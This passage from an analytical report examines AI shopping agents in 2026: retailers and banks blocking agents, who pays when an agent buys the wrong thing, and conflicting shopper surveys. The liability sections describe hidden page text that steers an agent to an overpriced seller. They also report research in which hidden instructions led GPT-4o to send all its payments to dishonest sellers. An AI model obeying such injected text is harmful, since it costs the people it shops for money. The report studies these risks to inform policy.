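Amazon has its own AI tools to promote. It launched AI agents in 2025, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion, and in 2026 it combined Rufus, its shopping chatbot, with its voice assistant, Alexa. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes Amazon as blocking outside agents while it builds its own. Amazon told the district court that its shopping agent differs from Perplexity's, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping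 Bots*. One difference is that Amazon decides what customers see, including any ads, when they use its assistant in its store.

If Amazon objected mainly to hidden agents, it should be more willing to admit those that identify themselves. OpenAI signs its dots' requests, yet Amazon was still stopping agents from buying in November. Under the terms of Kaba's letter, Perplexity had to identify its agent and then respect whatever Amazon decided about it, although Amazon said it welcomed discussions with AI companies. Identification therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for access, which fits the critics' explanation better than Amazon's. But a cautious company might also keep out identified agents while it waits for them to become more reliable.

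Walmart faces much the same security risks and admitted Muse two months after Amazon blocked it. But Walmart built a separate access point for agents where it controls the product list, so it could let them in and still keep its influence over shoppers. Amazon could probably build something similar.

Amazon may not feel much need to let agents in. PYMNTS found that 59.7 percent of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website. If people ask a chatbot which lamp to buy and then buy it at Amazon, Amazon gets the sale, shows its ads and keeps the customer's data. Kitson expected the block to have little effect on Amazon's total sales because few people shopped through agents.

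Meta has a commercial interest too. Muse carries no advertising, but Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A shopping agent that can't buy from Amazon is less useful to its users and therefore less valuable to Meta.

### United, Schwab and JPMorgan

Other companies also kept agents out that autumn, usually with less publicity. Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sold through Google's AI tools but didn't let agents use its own checkout, according to PYMNTS. The shopping channel QVC did let agents complete purchases.

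United Airlines said on 11 November that it would block agents from booking tickets. Constantin reported this two days later and said that the broker Charles Schwab and the bank JPMorgan were also blocking AI agents.

United's reasons may resemble Amazon's. An airline also earns money by selling extras on its own pages, such as seats with more legroom, and an agent looking for the cheapest fare might skip them. But an agent's mistakes cost more with flights than in a shop, because a ticket for the wrong day may be expensive to change, while a customer can return a lamp. The airlines' trade association, Airlines for America, had already filed a brief in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

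For a bank or a broker, the main danger is what an agent could do after signing in. At Amazon, a hijacked agent can order unwanted goods to a saved address, but the customer can usually return them. At a bank, it could transfer someone's savings to a stranger, who may move the money again within minutes. Mistakes by an agent that hasn't been hijacked can also be hard to undo. If a customer asks an agent to sell $500 of a stock and it sells 500 shares, the broker can't simply cancel the sale because someone else now owns the shares, and buying them back may cost more than they sold for.

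Banks also watch for logins that don't look like the customer's, to catch thieves with stolen passwords. An agent that signs in from a data center at three in the morning looks much like one of those thieves. If a bank ignored such logins, real thefts would be harder to notice. Shops have a similar problem with fraud, but usually with less money at stake.

Banks and brokers have commercial reasons too, since they would rather show customers their offers of loans and savings accounts than have an agent compare rates. But advertising explains much less of a bank's caution than of Amazon's.

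A bank can also refuse agents without cutting customers off from AI altogether. Customers who want ChatGPT to review their spending need to share only their account records, which a bank can provide without letting software move money. A shop can't offer a similar compromise to customers who want an agent to buy things for them.

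## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

When an AI agent buys something its owner didn't want, the customer or the retailer usually takes the loss. The card issuer sometimes pays if there was fraud, but the company that made the agent rarely has to pay. By early December 2026 no US law specifically covered purchases by AI agents, so customers, stores and banks had to rely on rules written for human shoppers.

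Those rules separate fraud disputes from consumer disputes. In a fraud dispute, the customer claims they never authorized the payment. In a consumer dispute, they accept that they made the purchase but complain about what they got, such as a lamp that arrived broken.

Either way, the issuer credits the customer and normally takes the money back from the retailer. The retailer can contest this with evidence. If it loses the dispute, it forfeits the payment, pays a fee, and often doesn't get the goods back.

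### The user approves boots in the wrong size

Suppose someone asks an OpenAI dot for hiking boots in size 10. The dot adds a $90 pair in size 9 to the cart, and the user approves the purchase in ChatGPT Wallet without noticing the mistake.

If the approval screen showed the wrong size and the user approved it, the user authorized the purchase. The screen lists the store, items, total, card, delivery details and any recurring charges, according to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's help page and terms. The approval covers only those details, and the Wallet must ask again if an important one changes before payment.

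The user's best option is to return the boots. If the store offers free returns, it pays for the shipping. If the sale was final, the user has to keep boots that don't fit. OpenAI's terms state that it isn't the merchant and doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it to, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026).

A dispute would probably fail. Regulation Z, the main federal rule on credit card disputes, lets a customer report a billing error if the goods differ from what the seller agreed to deliver. Here, the store delivered the size 9 it had agreed to send.

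The user would have a much better case if the screen had shown size 10 but the dot had selected size 9 on the store's page, because the approval wouldn't cover those boots. By default, the store would bear the loss unless it could show that the order matched both its listing and what the user approved. It would be paying for a mistake by OpenAI's software, even though it had shipped what the dot ordered.

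### What "eligible disputes" leaves out

OpenAI says Wallet users keep their card's "protections for eligible disputes." Those protections are narrower than they sound. The example in the launch announcement, which Newsroom America carried, is a defective item. In its advice to merchants, Chase lists other common consumer disputes: goods that never arrived or didn't match their description, charges for a canceled subscription, and refunds the store never processed.

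In all of these cases, the complaint is about the retailer. A customer who chose badly normally has no claim, and the same probably applies when an agent chose badly for them.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of an agent booking a family vacation on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorized and every company delivered what the agent ordered, so it is unclear whom the family should dispute the charges with.

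Jack Forestell, a Visa executive, told The American Bazaar that disputes would still depend on whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He said the approach might change if both had done their part and something still went wrong.

American Express has promised the most protection. In April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which would cover charges caused by an AI agent's mistake. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must be registered with the company and must send it a record of what the customer asked for and confirmed. The customer must first try to return the item. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable costs resulting directly from the mistake.

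This could cover the boots if the record includes the customer's original request, which would show that the dot got the size wrong. If the record contains only the approved cart, it would show that the dot bought what the customer confirmed.

American Express also warned that it might reject claims based on subjective requests, such as one for the "best" boots. This is understandable because the company can check a shoe size but not whether another pair was better, although people often use an agent because they don't know which pair is best.

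The protection was not in effect when the company published those terms. It is unclear whether Wallet purchases had it by early December. American Express said only that those purchases kept the benefits and protections of the customer's card.

### A web page steers the agent to another seller

Suppose the user wants a particular pair of headphones that a well-known store sells for $60. An unknown seller uses hidden text on its page to tell AI agents that all other sellers' stock is counterfeit. The user's agent acts on this claim and puts that seller's $75 pair in the cart.

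The user sees the seller's name and the $75 price and approves both. The screen doesn't show that the same headphones cost $60 elsewhere, so the user has little reason to object.

If genuine headphones arrive, the user has overpaid by $15 and probably can't recover the difference through the card, but they could return the headphones if the seller allows it. If the headphones are fake or never arrive, an ordinary consumer dispute should work, and the seller should lose the money. If the seller has disappeared, its payment processor may have to cover the loss.

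The seller's deception might break existing consumer protection law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, according to Chargeflow. He warned against using agents to shield companies from blame and said that audit trails show what happened. His remarks, made at an event, don't create a rule that customers can use to recover $15.

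The customer would have much stronger rights if the page had tricked the agent into revealing a bank login than if it had misled the agent into buying something. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief makes it with login details stolen or obtained by fraud.

The customer would be in an even weaker position if the agent could buy without approval. Visa's rules first addressed agents directly in April 2026, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. Chargeflow reports that rule 4.1.23.10 in the October edition makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. Chargeflow sells dispute services to merchants, so it has an interest in making these risks look serious, but it cites the rule numbers and the date of the edition.

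Another Visa rule requires the agent to stay within the customer's criteria. The $75 purchase would break that rule if the customer had written "buy only from the manufacturer," but not if they had written only "under $100."

Customers may not get their money back even after a clear breach. Visa can remove the agent's provider from its program, but it hasn't created a separate procedure for disputes about agents or told issuers how much weight to give the cardholder's responsibility. Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them, and Mastercard has put its requirements for agents into separate programs.

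### An agent with a $50 limit orders something nobody wanted

Suppose a customer lets Muse spend up to $50 at Walmart without approval, and Muse orders $48 of protein powder that nobody in the house asked for.

The easiest solution is again a return, which Walmart also allows for agents' mistakes. Walmart would then bear the cost, and it is unclear whether Walmart could recover any of it from Meta.

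If the customer can't return the powder, perhaps because it has been opened, the card offers less help. Under Regulation Z, a credit card purchase counts as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the customer's conduct led others to believe the buyer had permission. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) argues that this could cover an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Walmart has a particularly good argument for apparent authority, because the customer told Walmart directly that Muse could buy.

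Federal law also lets credit card customers withhold payment from the issuer in some disputes, but generally only if the purchase cost more than $50. If Walmart's limit applies per order and a customer sets it at $50, the agent's orders would all be too small to qualify. The card networks' dispute rules may still help the customer.

ChatGPT Wallet accepted only credit cards at launch, so debit card rules didn't apply to purchases made with it. But a Walmart customer might have a debit card saved in their account. Payments with that card come under Regulation E, which defines an unauthorized transfer as one made by someone else "without actual authority" and without benefit to the customer (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021).

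That definition seems to favor the customer, because nobody told Muse to buy protein powder. But Goodwin points out that a transfer counts as authorized if the customer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent did something the customer didn't intend. The customer generally has to tell the bank when that permission ends. Someone who deletes Muse's profile at Walmart may therefore want to tell the bank too.

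This reasoning may not apply at Walmart. Muse never receives the card number, so the customer could argue that they never gave it any payment credentials. Regulation E also doesn't specify whether an AI agent counts as a person with authority to move money. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the shopping agent as the customer's tool. If a court took the same view of a payment, it would conclude that the customer bought the powder themselves.

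Lande (2026) warned in *New Reg E Liability* that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe customers under Regulation E. Courts and regulators had not settled the question by December, and Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents.

| What happened | Did the customer authorize it? | Who could reverse it | Who probably loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved size 9 boots and received them | Yes | The store, through a return | The store or the customer, depending on the return policy |
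| The user approved size 10, but the dot ordered size 9 | Probably not | The store or the issuer | The store |
| Hidden text led the dot to real but overpriced headphones | Yes | The seller, through a return | The customer, if the seller refuses |
| Hidden text led the dot to fake headphones | Yes, but the goods don't match the listing | The issuer | The seller, or its payment processor if the seller can't pay |
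| Muse bought unwanted protein powder within its limit | Probably | Walmart, through a return | Walmart, or the customer if a return isn't possible |
| A thief used a stolen card or login | No | The issuer | The issuer or the store, depending on how they checked the payment |

### How an approval record helps a store

Suppose the person with the size 9 boots tells their card issuer that they never bought any boots.

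Chase advises merchants to answer such claims with proof of authorization, such as a matching security code, the customer's IP address or their device ID. Merchants can also show earlier undisputed purchases by the same customer. The IP address and device ID are much weaker evidence when a dot does the shopping, because they may be OpenAI's. The Wallet's record that the user approved those boots with a face scan could replace them.

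A customer may also honestly mistake their own purchase for fraud. According to Park, the Wallet warns users that the last four digits on a receipt may differ from those on their card, because the payment uses a substitute number. The mismatch could easily mislead someone checking an old receipt. A record of the customer's approval could settle the matter without a dispute.

The record can also help the customer, perhaps even against OpenAI if the dot bought something that was never on the approval screen.

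But it can work against a customer whose agent misunderstood them, because it may not show that they first asked for size 10. The software company TinyFish says that, for disputes in general, card companies don't yet collect evidence of what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request or why it chose one product over another.

A store also can't rely on getting the Wallet record from OpenAI before the deadline for answering a dispute. OpenAI's terms allow it to share these records, according to Chargeflow, but it is unclear how quickly it would. The store should therefore keep its own copy of each order. Visa's rules require an order confirmation for an agent's purchase to remain available for at least 120 days.

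Stores' insurance may also not cover an agent's mistakes. Some fraud-prevention companies promise to repay retailers if an order the company approved is later disputed, but these guarantees often cover only fraud, and a complaint about the wrong boots may count as a consumer dispute.

### Should AI companies share the loss?

Wagman proposes deciding in advance who pays, for example by asking which company could have prevented the mistake most cheaply. If a dot reads "size 10" and orders size 9, OpenAI should probably pay. If the store mislabeled the boots, the store should pay. If the user asked for "good boots" and then rejected a reasonable pair, the user should probably pay.

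When the card industry introduced chip cards, it made companies that hadn't adopted the technology responsible for certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave stores and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule could encourage AI companies to make agents that ask about an unclear size instead of guessing.

It would be harder to apply to agents, though, because people can disagree about whether an instruction was clear, while it was easy to check whether a store had a chip reader. AI companies might also pass the cost on to users through higher subscription prices, or ask them for approval more often.

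Wagman doubts that AI and payment companies will agree on a rule by themselves, because each would prefer someone else to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US banks, has pointed to possible gaps in both debit and credit law but did not call for immediate new rules.

The European Commission went further on 11 November, when it proposed the Digital Fairness Act. According to Chargeflow, people using an agent for the first time would choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet certain conditions, such as a maximum price, or none. If the agent's maker was earning money from the deal, it would have to disclose this and get the customer's confirmation. Companies that broke the law could be fined up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. The proposal doesn't specify who pays for a disputed purchase, and the European Parliament and member states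 still have to agree on it.

### When a store or bank declines a purchase the customer wanted

Stores and issuers can also mistakenly decline a legitimate purchase because an agent made it. The trade magazine The Green Sheet reported in July 2026 that such false declines were increasing as payment systems had trouble distinguishing malicious bots from agents that customers had asked to buy for them.

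Fraud systems learn from past orders, and those placed very quickly from data centers often came from criminals testing stolen cards. If few past orders came from legitimate agents, the systems have had little data from which to learn to tell those agents from criminals.

The usual way to check a suspicious payment is to ask the customer to confirm it, often with a code or in their bank's app. This works when the customer has just approved the purchase in the Wallet and still has their phone in hand, but much less well when an agent with a spending limit buys something while they are asleep.

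FBT Gibbons explains that agents also don't fit either of the two categories card networks use for online payments. In the first, which covers most payments, the customer starts the payment and is expected to be there to prove who they are. In the second, the merchant starts the payment under a permission the customer gave earlier, as with a subscription renewal. When an agent buys alone from a new store, the customer isn't present and there is no earlier purchase to refer to.

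According to Park, OpenAI asks retailers in its playbook to check that their fraud systems read the Forwarded header, a part of each request that can carry information about the user behind the agent. That information lets a store judge the order by more than OpenAI's cloud computer.

Some retailers may still prefer to decline too many orders. Visa monitors stores that receive a lot of fraud reports and disputes. In the US, the standard trigger is 1.5 percent of a store's online and other remote Visa sales, with at least 1,500 reports and disputes a month. Chargeflow gives a hypothetical example of a store with a dispute rate of 0.6 percent on ordinary orders. If agents placed 20 percent of its orders and customers disputed 6 percent of those, the overall rate would reach 1.68 percent:

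0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 0.6% = 1.68%

Visa's official calculation is more complicated, and nobody knows whether 6 percent is realistic. Chargeflow found no public figure for how often customers dispute agents' orders. A large store near the limit could still decide that agents aren't worth the risk.

Card issuers typically bear the loss from fraud when a purchase goes through a card network's agent program with a payment token and the required checks. This protects stores, but it also gives issuers more reason to decline payments they don't understand.

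A false decline never appears as a dispute, because no payment goes through. The store loses an $80 sale, and the customer may try another store or discover the next morning that the lamp is no longer on sale. OpenAI warned about false declines at launch, but Pogorelec reported no figure for them, so it is unclear how often they happened to Wallet users.

### Would approving each purchase catch the mistakes?

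There is also little public evidence on how often the agents people used in the 2026 season chose the wrong product. User approval would help with only some of the problems QAwerk's tests found in September. A user can reject a cart with the wrong total, but if the store's page wrongly describes a pair of boots as waterproof, the approval screen may repeat the error. Refund problems arise after the user has approved the purchase.

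Experiments from 2025 suggest how sellers can influence agents, although the models tested are now old. Researchers at Columbia and Yale built a mock online store and varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents favored products in the top row and products the store endorsed, but tended to avoid those marked as sponsored. Small changes to a product's description could also increase its sales substantially.

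Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. All the models they tested strongly favored the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. The researchers also tried to manipulate the customers' agents with hidden instructions. Under the strongest attacks, GPT-4o sent all its payments to dishonest sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. Newer models may do much better or fail in other ways.

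Having the buyer approve the cart would probably not have caught most of these errors. A buyer can spot the wrong size or an unfamiliar store, but can't see that the agent chose the first offer or ignored a better product in the third row. The agent could help by showing two or three alternatives, with prices, beside the item in the cart. The person who wanted headphones might then have noticed the $60 pair, unless the hidden text had also caused the agent to leave it out.

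## What shoppers said they would do

Pollsters surveyed shoppers about the 2026 season mostly between spring and October, before anyone could pay with ChatGPT Wallet or give Muse a spending limit at Walmart. Most respondents had probably used AI only to research products.

The consulting firm Bain's *2026 Holiday Shopping Outlook*, published on 3 September 2026, reported that 24 percent of US online shoppers planned to begin their holiday shopping on a generative AI platform such as ChatGPT, Claude or Google Gemini, up from 17 percent in 2025.

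Bain surveyed 950 Americans in October 2025 and 1,105 in August 2026. It asked the online shoppers among them where they would begin shopping and let them choose several answers, so they could choose both ChatGPT and Amazon. The share who chose Amazon slipped from 73 percent in 2025 to 71 percent in 2026. The share who chose the websites of retailers or brands rose nine points to 60 percent, and the share who chose AI platforms rose seven points.

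The rise for AI is probably real. If Bain's samples were comparable to random ones, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about four points. The two-point fall for Amazon could easily be due to chance.

Shoppers who start on an AI platform may buy elsewhere. Someone who asks ChatGPT what to get a nephew who likes chess, and then orders a chess set from Amazon, still belongs in the 24 percent. In *76% of shoppers plan to spend the same or more*, a report for the marketing company Impact, van Aardt (2026) describes AI tools and social media as playing a larger part when shoppers were discovering and considering products than when they paid.

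Another 13 percent of online shoppers told Bain they planned to use a retailer's own AI agent, such as Walmart's Sparky. Those shoppers are already shopping with that retailer, so they are closer to a purchase.

### Bain's 8 percent in the spring

In May, Bain had published a much lower figure. About 8 percent of US consumers said they began their online shopping with ChatGPT or another AI chatbot, according to Briggs (2026), in *Bain and Company*. Nearly 70 percent began on Amazon and more than half with Google search.

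Those shares add up to well over 100 percent, so the spring respondents, like those in August, could name more than one place. This rules out the easiest explanation for the gap between 8 percent in the spring and 24 percent in August, which is that the spring survey allowed only one answer.

The two surveys also covered different groups, which explains little of the gap between their results. The 8 percent is a share of all consumers, while the 24 percent is a share of online shoppers. Only 12 percent of people in Bain's August survey expected to buy all their gifts in stores. If none of them used chatbots, excluding them would raise the 8 percent to only about 9 percent.

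A bigger difference is that the spring question was about habits and the August one was about holiday plans, which people don't always carry out. Someone who reorders dish soap on Amazon every month could truthfully answer "Amazon" in the spring and still plan to ask ChatGPT about a present for their father.

Some of the gap may be real growth between spring and August, but the three figures don't form a trend. If they did, AI use would have halved over the winter, from 17 to 8 percent, and then tripled to 24 percent by the end of the summer. It makes more sense to compare the 24 percent with the 17 percent, since both concern holiday plans, and to treat the 8 percent as a rough measure of everyday habits.

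Small changes in a question can change the answer a lot. Bain also found, according to Briggs' article, that 44 percent of online buyers either start mostly with an AI model or split their searches between AI and ordinary search engines. In a November 2025 poll for AT&T, Morning Consult asked 2,002 adults whether they were more likely to use AI or traditional search to find holiday gifts. Only 9 percent chose AI, while 58 percent chose traditional search, according to the market research magazine Quirk's. A shopper who usually searches Google but sometimes asks ChatGPT could be in both Bain's 44 percent and AT&T's 58 percent.

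Rankings can also make AI look more popular than it is. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The AI-Powered Shopper Has Arrived* (2026) placed ChatGPT among the top three platforms for discovering products, ahead of Amazon. Bain's spring survey asked where people begin to shop, and respondents put Amazon far ahead of all chatbots combined. Discovering a product, by contrast, can mean coming across it anywhere.

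### From 28 percent to 69 percent

Surveys by other companies disagree even more. Bank of America found that 72 percent of Americans did not plan to use AI tools for holiday shopping, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*. At most 28 percent therefore planned to use them, whereas 69 percent of shoppers in Impact's survey planned to use AI in some form.

Most of the other results fall between these two. The trade outlet Retail Dive reported that Attentive, a marketing firm, had asked people about their recent use of AI. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, asked a similar question with the survey company Bizrate Insights. Narvar, which sells AI-powered software to retailers, asked people about their plans (CPA Practice Advisor, *65% of Consumers Say They Will Use AI for Holiday Shopping*, 2026). Visa asked what people would be willing to let AI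 do (Money Talks News, *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season’s Secret Santa?*, 2026). Shopify's *2026 Global Holiday Retail Report* (2026) is based on the largest of these surveys.

| Sponsor | Date (2026) | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 10–12 September | 2,062 US adults | Do you plan to use AI tools for holiday shopping? | 72% did not |
| Attentive | Mid-2026 | 600 US consumers | Have you used AI tools to manage purchases in the past three months? | 67% had |
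| Digital Commerce 360 and Bizrate | July | 1,018 online shoppers | Have you used AI for shopping in the past six months? | 40% had |
| Impact | July | 1,046 US adults who had recently bought online and planned to shop this season | Will you use AI tools in some form this season? | 69% would |
| Narvar | Published in August | 1,348 US shoppers who planned to buy online this season | Will you use AI for at least one part of your holiday shopping? | 65% would |
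| Visa | Published in October | More than 1,000 US adults | Would you let AI assist with your holiday shopping? | 65% would |
| Shopify | Before the season | 18,000 consumers in nine markets | Which shopping tasks would you leave to AI? | Far fewer would leave it the purchase than a recommendation |

The questions in the table are paraphrases.

Sampling error explains very little of this spread. Even the smallest survey, Attentive's, would have a margin of error of only about four points if its sample were random.

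### Why the surveys disagree

The wording of the questions probably matters most. Visa asked what people would let AI do, while Bank of America and Impact asked what people planned to do. All three asked about price comparison and gift ideas, so their answers can be compared.

| Task | Comfortable letting AI do it (Visa) | Plan to use AI for it (Impact) | Plan to use AI for it (Bank of America) |
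|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices or finding deals | 61% | 34% | 17% |
| Gift ideas | 54% | 26% | 14% |

The tasks don't match exactly. Visa's 61 percent is for comparing prices alone, for example, and Impact's 26 percent includes personalized product recommendations. Still, for both tasks, the share of people comfortable with AI was more than three times the share who told Bank of America that they planned to use it. A person can be comfortable with AI comparing prices without intending to use it for that.

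Surveys also get higher totals when they count anyone who picks at least one task from a list. In Impact's survey, 69 percent of people planned to use AI in some way, though no single use drew more than 34 percent. The uses included summarizing reviews or long product descriptions (25 percent) and checking a local store's stock (24 percent). A person might tick review summaries on a list without thinking of them as "using AI for holiday shopping."

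The surveys also covered different periods, which makes their disagreement harder to explain, because more people should have used AI in six months than in three. Attentive found that 67 percent had used it over three months, while Digital Commerce 360 found 40 percent over six. Attentive asked about managing purchases with tools such as Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT, and naming the tools may have helped people remember using them. Its respondents may also have used AI more.

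Some companies surveyed only people who were likely to use AI. Impact required respondents to have bought something online in the past six months, have a say in household purchases and intend to shop during the season. Narvar's respondents all planned to buy online, according to Chain Store Age (2026). Bank of America's survey represented all adults, including those who never shop online.

But even this can't account for the whole gap between Bank of America's and Impact's figures. If everyone in Bank of America's 28 percent met Impact's conditions, then for both surveys to be right, only about 41 percent of adults (28 ÷ 69) could have met them. That seems far too low, since nearly nine in ten people in Bain's survey expected to buy at least some gifts online.

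The companies also found their respondents in different ways. According to an October report in EconoTimes, Ipsos ran Bank of America's poll with a nationally representative probability sample, meaning people were chosen at random. The margin of error was 2.2 points. Impact got its respondents from a panel provider's networks. If people on such panels are more comfortable with technology than the general public, a larger sample won't correct that bias.

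Impact's respondents were also fairly well off, with 54 percent reporting household incomes of $100,000 or more. Shopify found that frequent use of AI for shopping was more than twice as common in its highest income group as in its lowest, so a richer sample should produce a higher figure.

Shoppers' plans to use AI differ widely by age, but a survey's mix of ages has a smaller effect on its total. In Impact's survey, 86 percent of Generation Z planned to use AI, compared with 41 percent of baby boomers. At those rates, replacing boomers with members of Generation Z in a tenth of the sample would raise the total by only about 4.5 percentage points (0.10 × 45).

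Survey sponsors Attentive, Narvar and Impact all sell services to retailers, and retailers worried about falling behind on AI are likely customers. Narvar presented its 65 percent figure for consumers alongside the 8 percent of retailers who felt very confident about using AI to improve shopping. Shopify's report recommends Shopify Catalog, its tool for making products readable to AI. Bank of America has less to gain from either answer.

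A sponsor can get a useful headline from accurate survey results by choosing how to present them. Digital Commerce 360 found that 40 percent of online shoppers had used AI in the previous six months, 18.7 percent hadn't but were interested or curious, and 35.8 percent had no interest. A company selling AI tools could combine the first two groups and report that nearly 59 percent were using AI or open to it. A skeptic could report, just as accurately, that most online shoppers hadn't used it.

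Optimove, another marketing technology company, surveyed 648 US consumers in the spring and reported that 72 percent consult AI assistants for gift ideas, according to PPC Land (2026). In Bank of America's poll, the same percentage didn't plan to use AI for holiday shopping at all. Bank of America's poll is the better guide to the general public because its sample was random and more than three times as large.

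A YouGov survey also came closer to Bank of America's result, finding that 34 percent of holiday shoppers planned to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to NewsRadio WHAM 1180's *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026). The figure for the whole season could be higher, since the question covered only part of it. Fifty-six percent of respondents worried about outdated information, which is a reasonable concern because prices change by the hour that weekend.

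### Did people lose interest in AI shopping?

Bank of America's survey is also the only one here that shows a decline in plans to use AI. The share of people who didn't plan to use it rose from 49 percent in 2025 to 72 percent in 2026. The bank said it asked the question the same way both times, so wording is unlikely to explain the change, and chance is also unlikely.

Other surveys, by contrast, found increases. In Bain's survey, the share of AI starters rose by seven points. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task. Visa's holiday survey a year earlier had put that share at 47 percent (HomePage News, *Visa*, 2025).

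These results can all be true, because the number of people who have ever tried AI for shopping can keep growing while some of them decide not to use it for gifts. Lora Monfared, who runs consumer credit card products at Bank of America, told Sataua that last year's curiosity may have worn off and suggested "a bit of AI fatigue."

Among people who didn't plan to use AI, 42 percent gave personal or ethical reasons, 37 percent said AI made gifts less personal and 26 percent distrusted its recommendations. Colleen Kirk, a marketing professor at New York Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the effort of choosing a present gives people a sense of ownership over it, which they can lose if AI chooses for them. This may well explain why people avoid AI for gifts, but not the change since 2025, because gifts were just as personal then.

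Bank of America's 2025 result, which implied that up to 51 percent of Americans planned to use AI, may have been the unusual one. Deloitte (2025) surveyed 4,000 US consumers that same season and found that only 33 percent planned to use generative AI for holiday shopping. The bank's 2026 figure of 28 percent is much closer to Deloitte's than its 2025 result was. A modest fall in planned use, or none, is therefore more plausible than a collapse. The bank had no data on whether people were actually using AI less.

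### Letting an agent pay

People are much more cautious about letting AI pay. Bain's *Agentic AI poised to disrupt retail* (November 2025) reported that half of consumers weren't comfortable letting AI handle a whole purchase on its own. Bain added that trust was "rising fast."

Bain's own figure was still around half in Briggs' May 2026 article and in the 2026 version of Bain's *Agentic AI in Retail*. Bain may have repeated an old result instead of asking again, so this is weak evidence that opinion didn't change, and it doesn't show that trust rose. Shoppers also trusted retailers' own agents three times as much as outside ones, which favors Walmart's Sparky over Muse or a dot.

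Bain also found that 64 percent of US consumers had used AI to complete a purchase or were open to it, which looks more encouraging for AI companies. But completing a purchase with AI would include pressing "Buy" yourself in Instant Checkout, as well as letting AI pay unsupervised.

Visa asked more directly about payment. Only 23 percent of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle a payment for them, although 72 percent had used an AI assistant (Bacudo, 2026, *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*). 61 percent said they would trust Visa to manage payments by agents.

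That contrast favors Visa, which paid for the survey. Visa is a familiar brand whose cards already come with fraud protection, while "generative AI" is a technology with no customer service line. Someone who adds a Visa card to ChatGPT Wallet relies on both Visa and an AI agent, and neither figure shows how many people would accept that combination.

The Harris Poll carried out the survey behind the 23 percent figure on 26–28 May, according to Visa (2026), although Money Talks News and Wahba both cited the figure in the autumn. The survey took place more than three months before Meta launched Muse and almost six months before OpenAI launched the Wallet. It can't show whether the Wallet's face scans or Walmart's spending limits made people more willing.

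In August, the marketing agency Croud reported that 69 percent of Americans were open to AI buying things for them, according to MediaPost's *Study* (2026). That is three times Visa's figure, but being open to the idea takes much less confidence than trusting AI with a payment now. Croud also found that 39 percent of AI users checked a recommendation against at least four sources before buying. People who check that carefully seem unlikely to let AI handle the whole purchase soon.

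The consulting firm Accenture studied more than 25,590 people in 16 countries. Three in four consumers trusted AI more than a close friend to advise them on a purchase, according to Ivey Business Journal's *Winning the 2026 Holiday Shopping Season* (2026). But only one in ten already trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval, as Hale (2026) reported in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more*.

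Few of these questions describe what people could do by Black Friday. Accenture's figure of one in ten is more relevant to Walmart's spending limits than to ChatGPT Wallet, which requires approval for every purchase. Shopify came closest to describing the Wallet when it asked whether people would let AI build a cart if they completed the purchase themselves. Respondents were more comfortable with that than with letting AI buy for them.

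Visa's own test gave shoppers some reason for caution. In the autumn, Visa sent 22 personal AI agents on 15 shopping trips each for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reported that only 57 percent of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the TV had to work for gaming. The share of trips that ended in a suitable purchase may have been lower, since the 57 percent includes suggestions.

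## What AI shopping traffic and sales amounted to

AI services sent nearly twice as many visits to US retail sites on Cyber Monday 2026 as a year earlier, but those visits probably brought in less than 4 percent of the day's online sales. Orders placed by AI agents made up much less. Stripe counted $20 million in such orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, when Americans spent $41.5 billion online.

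### How companies count AI shopping

Adobe, which sells analytics software to retailers, counts AI traffic by clicks. Its *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) draws on more than a trillion visits to US retail sites. If someone asks ChatGPT for a reading lamp and clicks on a link to a store, Adobe counts the click as AI traffic. But a shopper who reads ChatGPT's advice and then types in the store's address leaves no click to count, so AI traffic understates how many shoppers got help from AI.

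Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, estimates the sales that AI "influenced." Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) explains that such figures count every purchase in which AI played any part. They can include a lamp that the shopper found through the store's own recommendation tool, without opening a chatbot. They also include purchases that shoppers would have made anyway.

Reports on AI-influenced sales can easily omit the word "influenced." In November, Salesforce forecast $75.8 billion of such sales, which The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) called "AI-Driven Sales" in its headline.

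Forter, a fraud-prevention company, and Stripe count only orders that an agent placed, a much narrower measure. Each sees only the payments that pass through its own systems, and may miss orders from agents it mistakes for human shoppers.

| Measure | Who publishes it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
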